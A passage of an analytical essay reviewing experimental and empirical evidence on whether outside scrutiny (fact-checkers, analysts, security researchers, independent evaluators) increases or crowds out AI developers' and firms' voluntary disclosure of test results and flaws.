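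The effect of feedback matters for AI because audiences rarely get any. If a developer withholds a bad test result, readers of the system card usually never learn that they were too trusting. An outsider who reveals the result gives them that feedback, and might make them more suspicious of the next omission. That suspicion could encourage developers to disclose, an effect that models with fully rational audiences leave out. But a public that hears about one hidden result a year would presumably learn more slowly than a player who gets feedback every round.

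### Why outsiders matter more when audiences are trusting

In standard theory, a developer publishes a result if everyone knows it has one, so an outsider has nothing to add. But if the audience trusts the developer despite its silence, the developer can hide its worst results, and an outsider can correct the audience's mistake.

The uniform example gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Suppose that after silence, a trusting audience's guess falls halfway between the correct guess and 0.5, the average quality of all models. Halfway is an invented figure, not an estimate from the experiments. The outsider finds half of what the developer has and nothing else.

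| Chance the developer has a result | Audience | Share of its results the developer publishes without an outsider | Reduction in mean squared error from adding the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reads silence correctly | 59% | 0.0067 |
| 50% | Trusting | 54% | 0.0076 |
| 90% | Reads silence correctly | 76% | 0.0029 |
| 90% | Trusting | 62% | 0.0071 |
| 100% | Reads silence correctly | 100% | 0 |
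| 100% | Trusting | 67% | 0.0062 |

Trust makes little difference when the developer may well have never run the test. But it more than doubles the outsider's value when the developer almost certainly has a result, as with dangerous-capability scores at release.

The outsider also crowds out less disclosure when the audience is trusting, because an audience that infers little from the developer's silence also infers little from the outsider's. When the developer has a 90% chance of having a result, the outsider raises the disclosure threshold by 0.024 if the audience is trusting, compared with 0.059 if it reads silence correctly.

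This argument requires the outsider to reveal the actual result. In Chen and Jin's experiment, a moderately accurate public signal left trusting audiences worse informed, so a rough benchmark may not work as well.

Developers can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. A developer that runs forty tests can publish only the eight that look best. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies senders who choose which provable evidence to show from a larger pool, and measures the effects of this selection separately from those of concealment. Players' behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions. An outsider who picks a test before seeing any results would be a useful check on a developer that publishes selectively, although outsiders who publish only successful attacks are also being selective.

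### Do people expect evidence to win others over?

In Kartik and colleagues' model of costly disclosure, outside evidence matters because the developer expects it to bring the audience's beliefs closer to the developer's private belief. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether people expect this.

The experiment involved 603 Americans recruited online and used twelve factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. In the most relevant treatment, 202 participants estimated the chance that a statement was true, then saw the estimate that a group of earlier participants had given. Each member of that group had later received a hint, which was right either 65% or 90% of the time. The 202 participants knew how reliable the hints were but not their content, and had to predict the group's average estimate after the hints.

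When participants were within five percentage points of the group's view, they expected the hints to change little on average. This fits the prediction that separate outside evidence has no effect on disclosure if neither publishing nor hiding costs anything. When they disagreed with the group, they expected weak hints to bring its view an average of 12 points closer to their own, and strong hints an average of 17.

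The results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the difference between weak and strong hints is much too small. For a group that starts at 50%, Bayes' rule implies that weak hints should close 9% of the disagreement and strong hints 64%. Weak hints can never close more than 9%, so even the most extreme disagreement could not produce the average of 12 points. Some of those 12 points may come from participants guessing closer to the middle of the scale, since most of the groups started at 20% or below, or at 90% or above. For politically charged statements, participants expected about the same shift from both kinds of hint.

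If developers think this way, the presence of an outsider may affect their disclosure more than the outsider's quality does. A mediocre benchmark could then encourage or discourage disclosure nearly as much as a rigorous one, even though the public would learn much less from it. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment had anything to disclose. Agranov and Detkova also suggest that strict voluntary tests may deter fewer firms than theory predicts, which is mildly encouraging for designers of voluntary AI audits.

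### Adding a fact-checker or a rival

In *Reducing misinformation on social media*, Rentschler and Samad (2026) paid 201 students to play publishers and readers. A publisher chose how accurate its message would be, from 50% to 100%, and paid more for higher accuracy. The reader saw the message and its accuracy, then decided whether to endorse the message. An endorsement earned the publisher $10. The reader gained $10 by endorsing a true message and lost $10 by endorsing a false one.

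Some games added a second publisher, an automatic fact-checker, or both. The fact-checker had a 25% chance of deleting a false message, and if it did, the publisher had to pay for a new one. In theory, a publisher without a rival should choose lower accuracy when there is a fact-checker, because readers can trust a message more once it has survived the check. A reader who would insist on 75% accuracy without the fact-checker should accept 69% with it.

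| Game | Average accuracy that publishers chose | Approximate share of messages reaching readers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher | 74.3% | 74% |
| One publisher and a fact-checker | 75.4% | 80% |
| Two publishers | 81.1% | 81% |
| Two publishers and a fact-checker | 78.7% | 83% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. With one publisher, the predicted crowding out didn't happen, and readers got the full benefit of the fact-checker. With two publishers, accuracy was 2.4 points lower with a fact-checker than without one. Rentschler and Samad interpret this as an adverse effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.189). Even if it is real, readers probably still saw slightly more true messages when there was a fact-checker.

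Publishers in this game couldn't withhold anything, so their choice of accuracy is more like a developer's choice of how carefully to test than its choice of what to publish. The experiment is some evidence against the worry that developers will test less because outsiders are checking. The evidence is fairly weak because the experiment tried only one rate of checking, and in the earlier secret-testing example the developer stopped testing only when the rate of checking was higher.

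Competition had the larger effect on accuracy. Competing senders also reveal more in games where they can prove what they disclose, even though receivers remain about as naive about what silence implies. But the competitors in these games are more like rival AI developers than like outside researchers, who have no model to sell.

Checking can help even when it covers only part of what a sender claims. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), senders made two-part claims, and at most one part could be verified. The experiment compared games in which the receiver chose which part to verify, the sender chose, or there was no verification. Receivers did better with verification than without it, which is encouraging for outsiders who can check only part of a system card.

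### An experiment with AI products

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how disclosure affects people choosing an AI system. Each of the 330 online participants made 30 decisions, which involved spotting skin cancer in photographs, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned them £0.10.

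Good systems were right 90% of the time, and the others, which economists call lemons, 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the condition. Participants weren't told how many, but they learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, so it identified only two-thirds of them. Full disclosure added a data-quality score that identified the rest. There were 50 participants for each number of lemons under no disclosure, and again under partial disclosure. Full disclosure was tested only with nine lemons, on 30 participants.

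| Lemons out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Effect of partial disclosure on the odds of delegating to a lemon | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Down 91% | 1.2 |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Down 60% | 0.8 |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | Down 55% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure improved people's choice of system but did not significantly change how often they used AI. When six of the systems were lemons, it should also have increased AI use, because Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which made delegating to AI worthwhile only with the scores.

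The scores helped least when lemons were most common. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with high scores were lemons, and the best response was to use no AI. Participants given no or partial disclosure still delegated about a third of their decisions. Their estimates of how many systems were lemons didn't improve significantly over time, despite the feedback.

Full disclosure produced about three more right answers per ten decisions than no disclosure. Participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest this may be due to overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI.

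The experimenters set the level of disclosure, so the experiment can't show whether outside discovery changes what developers disclose. It does bear on whether the public gains from what outsiders publish, because buyers can use an accuracy score no matter who supplies it. Outside findings about safety resemble the partial scores, since a model with no published jailbreak may still be vulnerable. Such findings would help buyers most when sound models are common, and much less when most models have undiscovered flaws. A bad choice in this experiment hurt only the person who made it, so buyers may make less use of scores about harm to other people.

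### From players to companies

Students and online workers playing for small sums may be poor stand-ins for AI developers. Participants earned an average of about $21 in Rentschler and Samad's experiment and £4.40 in Erlei and colleagues'. A developer deciding whether to publish a damaging result has far more at stake, and it can ask lawyers and communications staff how people will react. That could make it better than a student at judging when staying silent will benefit it.

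Real audiences also differ from laboratory ones. A regulator who reads system cards for a living should be harder to fool than a player who has just learned the rules. An ordinary chatbot user may be easier to fool, because the user may not know which tests to expect, while the player knows that the sender has a number.

No experiment appears to have varied what an outsider pays to search for a flaw and then measured how much the informed player discloses. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari's *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* varies the number of informed senders, Burdea and colleagues vary who controls verification, and Rentschler and Samad impose a fact-checker with a fixed success rate. Zhou's experiment comes closer because it varies how easily the audience can check a message, but its senders are partly bound by a plan.

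The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A third player could join Jin and colleagues' game and pay to see the sender's number. Everyone would know the price, and the experimenter would vary it. Sometimes the sender would need to have no number, because otherwise theory predicts full disclosure at any price.

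## Evidence from financial analysts and software security

Outside scrutiny of companies in finance and software goes back decades and is well documented. Analysts at brokerage firms study listed companies and forecast their earnings, while security researchers look for bugs in programs that other people wrote. In finance, researchers can measure disclosure directly by counting how often a company publishes its own forecasts before and after the number of analysts covering it changes. The software studies mostly measure how fast companies repair flaws.

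### Firms publish more after losing analysts

Comparing firms that have many analysts with firms that have few would reveal little about whether analyst coverage affects disclosure. Analysts often drop a firm they expect to do badly, to avoid publishing a recommendation to sell, and a firm in trouble may change its disclosure for other reasons. *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2009) provides a cleaner comparison. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 American brokerage firms closed their research departments because the business had become less profitable. As a result, firms lost an analyst in 4,429 cases, and the paper found that these losses carried no information about the firms' future prospects.

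Share prices nevertheless fell by 0.45% to 1.12% on the day, depending on the benchmark. Private investors sold, while institutions, which can more easily do their own research, bought. The published version, Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012), adds that prices fell further when the analyst who stopped covering the stock had more precise information.

In *Shaping Liquidity*, Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) quote a larger price fall, of 1.12% to 2.61%, from the published version. To study how the firms responded, they took 2,095 cases in which a firm lost at least one analyst in a quarter and matched each with a similar firm that had lost none. All the firms had a history of publishing guidance, meaning their own statements about future earnings.

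Before losing analysts, 27.5% of the affected firms issued a forecast in a given quarter. In the quarter of the loss, the chance of a forecast rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the matched firms, and it stayed three to four points higher for the next three quarters. The average firm had about seven analysts and usually lost one, so losing roughly 14% of its analysts made a firm about 18% more likely to publish a forecast. Although this relative increase is large, only about one affected firm in twenty published a forecast that it would otherwise have skipped.

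Firms do seem to be responding to the loss of information. Some firms lost a market maker, a dealer who keeps a share easy to trade, but did not lose an analyst. Their shares also became harder to trade, but they published no more than before.

Firms also responded differently to different analysts:

| Analyst lost | Rise in the chance of a forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Served only institutions | 1.2 (not significant) |
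| Served retail investors | 6.1 |
| Based more than 50 miles from the firm | 3.1 |
| Based within 50 miles | 9.0 |
| Not highly rated | 3.1 |
| Highly rated | 13.3 |
| Produced mostly industry-wide information | 2.5 |
| Produced mostly firm-specific information | 5.6 |

Frenkel and colleagues cite this study as support for crowding out, which their model predicts when outsiders mostly find what the firm already knows. The last two rows fit that reading. A firm is more likely to know its own order book than the state of its industry, and firms responded about twice as strongly when they lost an analyst who specialised in the firm. This isn't proof, because firms may simply respond more strongly to losing their most useful analysts. The accuracy of the lost analyst's forecasts made no difference to the response, which neither explanation easily accounts for.

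Firms without a history of guidance hardly reacted. Only 27 of 769 such cases led to guidance the next quarter. Firms that seemed to be managing their reported earnings, for example by habitually meeting or just beating analysts' forecasts, also reacted less. If AI developers behave similarly, changes in outside scrutiny will mostly affect those that already publish a lot, and will have less effect on those that are secretive or have something to hide.

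### What the public lost anyway

The extra guidance didn't fully replace the analysts. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured illiquidity, or how far trading moves a share's price. It rose after a firm lost an analyst, then partly fell back one quarter later among firms that published guidance. Among firms with no history of guidance, it initially rose three times as much and didn't recover significantly. So, as Frenkel and colleagues' model predicts, the public had less information after analysts left, even though firms disclosed more.

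The extra forecasts were also worse. Warren (2021), in *Analyst Coverage and Managers’ Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 901 cases in which a firm lost an analyst's coverage because a broker closed or merged. All the firms issued forecasts both before and after the loss. They published more forecasts afterwards, but accuracy fell by about 20% of its average level, and the errors tended to be optimistic. Accuracy fell most at firms with few long-term institutional shareholders or other monitors. The firms whose forecasts deteriorated most recovered only about half as much liquidity as the other firms.

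Warren can't establish that managers deliberately biased their forecasts. But the deterioration appeared mainly among managers who opportunistically sold their own shares soon after a forecast, and an optimistic forecast would have raised the price they got. The difference between these managers and the rest was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of deliberate bias at most.

The two studies differ on what the extra forecasts contained. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that firms became about 16% more likely to publish bad news after losing an analyst, with no increase in good news. Warren found some evidence of the reverse. Their samples differ, since Warren included mergers and dropped firms that didn't forecast in both periods, but neither paper establishes which result is right. The difference matters a lot for AI, because when outsiders leave, developers could fill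 the gap by publishing more warnings or take advantage of it by publishing more reassurance.

Warren's result also weakens an assumption behind most of the disclosure models, that a company can withhold information but can't distort it. A company can make an earnings forecast too optimistic, and a developer can do the same with a system card through its choice of test conditions and wording. Outsiders may therefore cause developers to publish more accurate information, even where they also cause them to publish less of it, and counting pages or test results wouldn't show the gain in accuracy.

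Outside scrutiny may affect what firms do as well as what they disclose. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Jing, Keasey and colleagues used two natural experiments and found that firms released more toxic pollution after some analysts stopped covering them. Analysts are paid to forecast profits, not to monitor pollution, so the finding suggests that general scrutiny can restrain behaviour that outsiders aren't specifically looking for.

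### More outsiders may not be the reverse of fewer

Easier searching for flaws increases outside scrutiny of AI models, whereas the broker closures reduced outside scrutiny of firms. If crowding out were symmetric, firms would publish less after gaining an analyst.

Anantharaman and Zhang (2008), in *Cover Me*, looked for both responses in 9,307 firm-years between 1997 and 2006. They compared the change in a firm's number of analysts with the change in its guidance over the following year. Guidance rose after coverage fell (coefficient 0.080, p = 0.02). After coverage rose, guidance also appeared to rise rather than fall, though the increase could be due to chance (coefficient 0.053, p = 0.10). Among fast-growing firms from 2001 onwards, guidance rose significantly in both cases, and about twice as strongly when firms lost analysts.

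Most of these changes in coverage were not accidental, as the broker closures were, and analysts may start covering a firm just when it has more to announce. The published version, Anantharaman and Zhang (2011), found a particularly clear response when coverage fell because a brokerage firm had shrunk, and again found no response when coverage rose. The analyst studies are therefore good evidence that firms disclose more when they lose coverage, but much weaker evidence that they disclose less when they gain it. The worry about AI is that developers will disclose less when outsiders start finding flaws.

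One reason for the asymmetry may be that disclosure is hard to stop. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier research in which share prices fell when firms announced they would stop giving guidance, and analysts read the announcements as implicit admissions that earnings would be lower than expected. An AI developer that dropped a familiar test from its next system card might raise similar suspicions. If so, any crowding out would first affect new kinds of test, which the developer would never start reporting, and this would be hard to detect.

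The studies also disagree about why firms responded. Balakrishnan and colleagues think managers were speaking directly to private investors, who had lost their source of research. Anantharaman and Zhang think managers wanted to win analysts back. Their main evidence is that public guidance rose after a loss of coverage only once Regulation Fair Disclosure applied. From October 2000, this rule stopped American firms from giving important information privately to selected analysts, so the timing suggests that managers had previously used private contact to attract analysts. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found no increase in coverage one quarter after the loss, so if managers were trying to attract new analysts, they hadn't succeeded by then.

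If Anantharaman and Zhang are right, the result applies poorly to AI, because a developer may well want more independent reviews of its model's coding ability but has less reason to attract people who will publish jailbreaks. The motive Balakrishnan and colleagues describe applies better. A developer could publish a safety result because customers have no other source for it.

### Journalists and short sellers

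Outside attention can also increase disclosure. *The Impact of Media Coverage on Voluntary Disclosure* (Lock, 2020) found that firms with more press coverage around one earnings announcement issued more guidance at and after the next. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 10% to 11% more guidance. These firms also issued more press releases and were more likely to hold conference calls.

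News coverage is far from random, so Lock used two changes at the *Wall Street Journal*. A redesign in January 2007 cut the paper's business coverage by 23%, and after News Corp took over, coverage rose by 34%. Business coverage at other newspapers didn't change significantly. Lock compared firms whose coverage moved between the top and bottom thirds with firms whose coverage stayed steady. Firms published more guidance when the paper covered them more, but the statistical evidence was only moderately strong (t-statistics of 1.73 to 2.30, where about 2 is the usual standard).

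Headlines without an article were more strongly associated with guidance than full articles were. According to Lock, this is because headlines spread news and make investors ask for more, whereas full articles also add information that can substitute for the firm's own. Both were positively associated with guidance overall, so the demand for more information seems to have outweighed the substitution.

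This may reconcile the findings on the press with those on analysts. Outsiders may encourage disclosure when they draw attention to a company but discourage it when they supply the information themselves. A public ranking of AI models' safeguards draws attention to developers and also supplies some of the information. In Lock's paper, however, firms issued more guidance after favourable coverage and less after unfavourable coverage. News about a broken safeguard is nearly always unfavourable, so it may discourage disclosure.

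Short sellers resemble flaw hunters more closely than financial analysts do, because they profit from finding bad news. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The best experiment also comes from short selling. From May 2005 to July 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission randomly chose a third of the stocks in the Russell 3000 index and lifted the price tests that restricted short selling in them.

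Three studies of this one experiment give three different accounts:

- Clinch, Li and Zhang, in *Short selling and firms' disclosure of bad news*, found that the chosen firms became more likely to forecast bad news and released it sooner. The effect was stronger for moderately bad news than for extremely bad news.
- Li and Zhang, in *Short selling pressure, stock price behavior, and management forecast precision*, found that managers made their bad-news forecasts less precise.
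- *Short sellers and corporate disclosure* found more good-news forecasts and no change in bad-news ones, although firms became more likely to release a bad forecast alongside good earnings.

The first two findings are compatible, since a firm can admit bad news more often and more vaguely. The third contradicts the first on whether bad-news forecasts became more common. Random selection makes the chosen firms comparable with the rest, but researchers still have to decide which forecasts to count and how to classify them. The safest reading is that pressure from people looking for bad news changed how firms presented it, and may or may not have increased how much they disclosed. An AI developer under similar pressure could report more flaws while describing each one less precisely.

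### When disclosure changes outside research

Disclosure can in turn affect how much outsiders investigate. Until the early 1990s, investors who wanted an American company's official filings had to wait for the post, follow the press or visit one of a few public reading rooms. Between 1993 and 1996, regulators moved companies in stages onto EDGAR, a system that put the filings online for free.

Bird, Karolyi and colleagues (2021), in *More is Less*, argue that EDGAR crowded out research into things the companies' own managers didn't know. Managers can learn such things from their share price, so they may invest more when the market values the firm highly. After a firm joined EDGAR, the link between its market valuation and its investment weakened by 36.9%. Bird and colleagues conclude that managers could learn less from prices because investors had switched from doing their own research to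 reading filings. The effect came mainly from shares that trade easily, where private research had been most profitable.

That is an indirect measure, since nobody observed the research itself. Gao and Huang (2020) studied the same rollout in *Informing the Market* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. After EDGAR was introduced, analysts in their data produced more information, and individual investors' trades became better predictors of returns. Both findings could be true if EDGAR helped outsiders analyse what companies already knew but drew them away from other research.

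A similar shift in AI would have mixed effects. A detailed system card could save outsiders from repeating the developer's tests. It could also lead them to focus on the risks the developer chose to cover, even though outsiders are most valuable for finding what the developer missed.

*Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research*, by Palmon, Peng and Yezegel, examines firms that stopped publishing quarterly guidance. After they stopped, share prices reacted more strongly to changes in analysts' recommendations, and analysts wrote longer, more frequent and more detailed reports. The increase was larger at opaque firms, and the effect reversed when firms resumed guidance. Firms choose when to stop, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the reversal makes a coincidence less likely.

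So analysts supply some of the information that a silent firm withholds, and firms make up for some of what is lost when an analyst stops covering them. This makes crowding out in AI harder to measure. If outsiders published most about the developers that disclosed least, the outsiders might have caused the silence or responded to it. Analysts can respond to silence more easily than AI evaluators can, because they can call a firm's customers or visit its shops. A safety researcher can't reconstruct an AI company's internal logs.

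### Deadlines and faster repairs

Publishing a software flaw speeds up its repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database. Once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

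Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than sellers of closed software. These results support the theory that a public deadline makes a company take account of harm to its customers. They don't show whether total harm fell, because attackers read published flaws too.

Google's Project Zero systematically pressures vendors to fix flaws in their software. Its researchers look for serious flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google's rivals, and normally give the vendor 90 days before publishing. *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022) reports that vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws sent to them under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Over the whole period, Linux developers took an average of 25 days and Microsoft took 83.

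Those figures show that large companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but there is no comparison group. Vendors might have become faster anyway, and they may treat a report from Google more urgently than one from a stranger.

Neither study measured whether vendors disclosed more of the flaws they had found themselves. In ordinary software, though, it is hard to repair a flaw without revealing it. A vendor that wants customers to install an update generally has to give them a reason, and anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. An AI developer whose model runs on its own servers can change it without telling anyone. Publication might therefore speed up repairs in AI as much as it did in software while producing much less disclosure.

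Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 that bears more directly on disclosure. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announces which vendor and product the flaw affects and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details. Everyone then knows that the vendor knows about a flaw. In Ebert and Schneider's model, revealing this much makes a company more willing to disclose the rest. AI researchers could easily copy the policy, although even naming the affected safeguard might help attackers.

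### Cheap bug-finding reaches maintainers

AI has reduced the effort of writing a bug report even more than the effort of finding a bug. This affected curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices and has a small group of maintainers. Its bug bounty began in 2019 and paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to identify real flaws, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted plausible AI-generated text. Maintainers had to read at least three times as many reports to find each real flaw. Curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

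AI was also helping curl at the time. In autumn 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent the project a long list of suspected problems, which led to about 50 fixes. The difference between useful and useless reports was whether somebody had checked the AI output before sending it. A bounty encourages people to send doubtful reports if sending one takes almost no effort, and the maintainers then have to check them.

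In most of the theoretical models, outsiders find more true facts when searching becomes easier. At curl, easier searching also produced false reports, which took up time that the maintainers could have spent on repairs or on looking for flaws themselves. Large numbers of weak reports can even protect a vendor from blame, because readers can't tell whether it ignored a warning or never had time to read it.

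AI developers should handle reports better than volunteers can, because they have staff and computing power. If a report includes the exact prompt, software can run it a hundred times and count how often it produces the reported behaviour. Reports about vaguer behaviour are harder to check. A complaint that a model encourages delusions, for example, may depend on weeks of private conversation and on a judgement about what the model should have done.

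As models get better at finding flaws, repair becomes the bottleneck. In Anthropic's internal testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it could write a working attack on the first attempt more than 83% of the time, according to Quartz, a business news site. US banks with access to the model had to work through the many flaws it found in their systems.

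In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The programme's original terms required partners to keep their findings within it. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. In this case, a sudden drop in the effort needed to find flaws at first led companies to agree to disclose less.

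The restriction lasted only until May 2026, when Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided that they allowed time for repairs and held back details that would help attackers. Critics had argued that smaller organisations were missing warnings they needed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured, so it isn't clear how much the criticism influenced the decision.

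Some partners did publish, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which both credited Mythos with finding more flaws than their usual methods could have. More discovery seems to have led to more disclosure here, but much of the discovery was by companies examining their own products, and flaws that a company has already fixed are the easiest to announce. The case is weaker evidence of what a company does with embarrassing flaws that it can't fix. It also concerns flaws that an AI model found in ordinary software, and developers may be less forthcoming about flaws in the AI models themselves.

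### Flaws without a clean patch

A software bug is usually in particular lines of code, and a patch either removes it or doesn't. An AI developer, however, can block a published jailbreak within a day while a reworded version still works. In data like that of Arora and colleagues, this would count as a fast repair. A better measure for AI would be how much more effort a new attack takes after the fix, which outsiders can estimate by attacking the model again.

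The lack of a clean patch also weakens the case for a fixed disclosure deadline, but mainly for jailbreaks, which may still work after 90 days. Publishing that a model flatters users or gives bad medical advice helps attackers very little, and users can protect themselves by relying on the model less. A long delay in disclosing such flaws has little benefit, even if fixing them requires retraining the model.

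Flaws that several developers share raise a further problem. Software has long had such flaws because many products reuse the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched a flaw faster when more vendors shared it, even when the others sold to different markets. Sharing a flaw therefore seems to increase the pressure on vendors to patch it, as well as adding confusion.

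Part of that pressure comes from the risk that somebody else will publish first. Suppose four AI developers privately know about the same jailbreak, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it in a given month. Each then faces a 49% chance that at least one of the other three will publish it that month. Each developer acts as an outside discoverer for the others, so one that planned to keep quiet until its next release has much less reason to expect the jailbreak to stay secret that long.

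However, shared flaws are harder to manage in AI models than in other software. Software vendors can usually check whether a product contains the faulty code, whereas an outsider who finds a jailbreak in one model has to test every other model to learn where else it works. The outsider also has to decide whom to warn, and each extra warning makes a leak more likely. If the outsider publishes as soon as the fastest developer has had ample time to respond, the slowest developer's customers may be exposed, but waiting for the slowest leaves everyone else's customers uninformed in the meantime.

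## Surveys of what developers and outsiders report

The disclosure record for AI developers is shorter than the one for earnings forecasts, but several surveys now measure what developers and outsiders publish about the same models. These surveys show how much the two groups report the same facts, though they can't separate cause from effect. Outsiders can supply a fact in a developer's place only if they have access to it.

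*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers the documents that developers released with 186 models up to the third quarter of 2025, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced 17 about their own models. The other 20 came from developers comparing their own models with other companies'.

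The survey covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Annotators scored the reporting on each topic:

- **0:** no evaluation.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- **2:** a concrete result, but little about the method.
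- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly or repeat it.

The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the test was sound or the model did well. A full account of a badly designed test can get a 3. The survey also leaves out joint evaluations by bodies such as UK AISI and METR, because those evaluations mostly cover dangers like biological weapons. It therefore provides little information on jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities.

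### How much of the gap is real

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. Much of that gap comes from how the two groups are scored. A developer's release documents get a score on all seven topics, including a zero for each topic they don't mention, while an outside source gets a score only on the topics it evaluates. A developer that published one excellent study of bias and nothing else would average 0.43, while an outsider that published the same study would average 3.

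Reuel and colleagues' other figures allow fairer comparisons:

| Who reported | Topics counted | Average detail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, at release | All seven | 0.56 |
| Developers, at release | Only those they reported on | 1.7 |
| Developers, after release | Only those they evaluated | About 2 |
| Outsiders | Only those they evaluated | 2.64 |

The first three rows are calculated from the published averages and counts, and the third is approximate. On this evidence, outsiders report in more detail than developers, but the difference is closer to one point than two. Even that difference may be overstated, because the survey counted developers' blog posts but accepted outside papers only if they had passed peer review. Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the type of company, the year and whether the model was open. Developers still scored lower on six topics,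 but the regression used the same zeros.

The zeros matter instead for what a customer can learn on the day a model comes out. Developers reported something in only a third of the cases where they could have. Later reports were fuller, but some came very late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did.

### Did disclosure fall where outsiders were active?

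Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting had declined over time, particularly on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, so their testing could have replaced some of the developers' reporting on bias. Replacement can't easily explain the decline in environmental reporting, because nobody can work out from a model's answers how much electricity was used to train it.

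Comparing all seven topics is a slightly better test. The middle columns below combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages for release documents. The last column covers outside evaluations over the whole period and counts an evaluation once for each model it tested.

| Topic | Detail at release, 2022–23 | Detail at release, 2024–25 | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1,388 |
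| Bias | 0.89 | 0.58 | 465 |
| Unequal performance | 0.71 | 0.72 | 386 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.46 | 164 |
| Privacy | 0.24 | 0.29 | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 0.93 | 0.49 | 154 |
| Working conditions | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0 |

Reporting on sensitive content hardly fell, although outsiders test it far more than anything else. The steepest proportional declines were in working conditions, which no outside source evaluated, and environmental cost. This suggests that crowding out was not the main cause, since it should have reduced reporting most where outsiders test most. The pattern also fits Frenkel and colleagues' basic model, in which tests that anyone can run on a released model do not change the disclosure threshold.

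Only bias fits the idea that outside testing crowds out developers' disclosure, and it fits only partly. Among the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias rose to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the average for environmental impact fell to 0.18. As far as anyone knows, outsiders hadn't stopped testing for bias, but 11 models are too few to show much.

This is a rough test for other reasons too. The earlier period covers 55 models and the later one 121, many from different companies, so some of the decline may come from newcomers that never reported much. But newcomers don't explain all of it, because Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. The published tables also give no dates for the counts of outside evaluations,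 so readers can't tell from them whether outside evaluations increased before developers cut back their reporting.

Comparing companies is even less informative. Google's release documents averaged 1.30, the highest of any company, and outsiders had evaluated its models 242 times. Alibaba's documents averaged 0.33, and outsiders had evaluated its models 216 times. Outsiders mostly choose popular models, and a model's popularity has no obvious connection with how much its developer discloses.

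### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, five from for-profit companies and the rest from nonprofits, universities and a civil society group. They showed the interviewees charts of the survey results and asked why reporting had changed.

A company employee who designs models said bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said companies often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business results or is something regulators require. Another said companies didn't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". A university researcher thought companies concentrated on toxic content because it can embarrass them, which fits the steady scores for toxic content. Others mentioned a shortage of staff and the time it takes to design a test where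 no good one exists.

No interviewee quoted in the paper said that developers report less because outsiders already do the work. This is only mild evidence against crowding out, because the interviewers don't seem to have asked about it directly and an employee might not notice it. One company interviewee suggested instead that universities and nonprofits end up studying risks because developers hesitate to highlight them.

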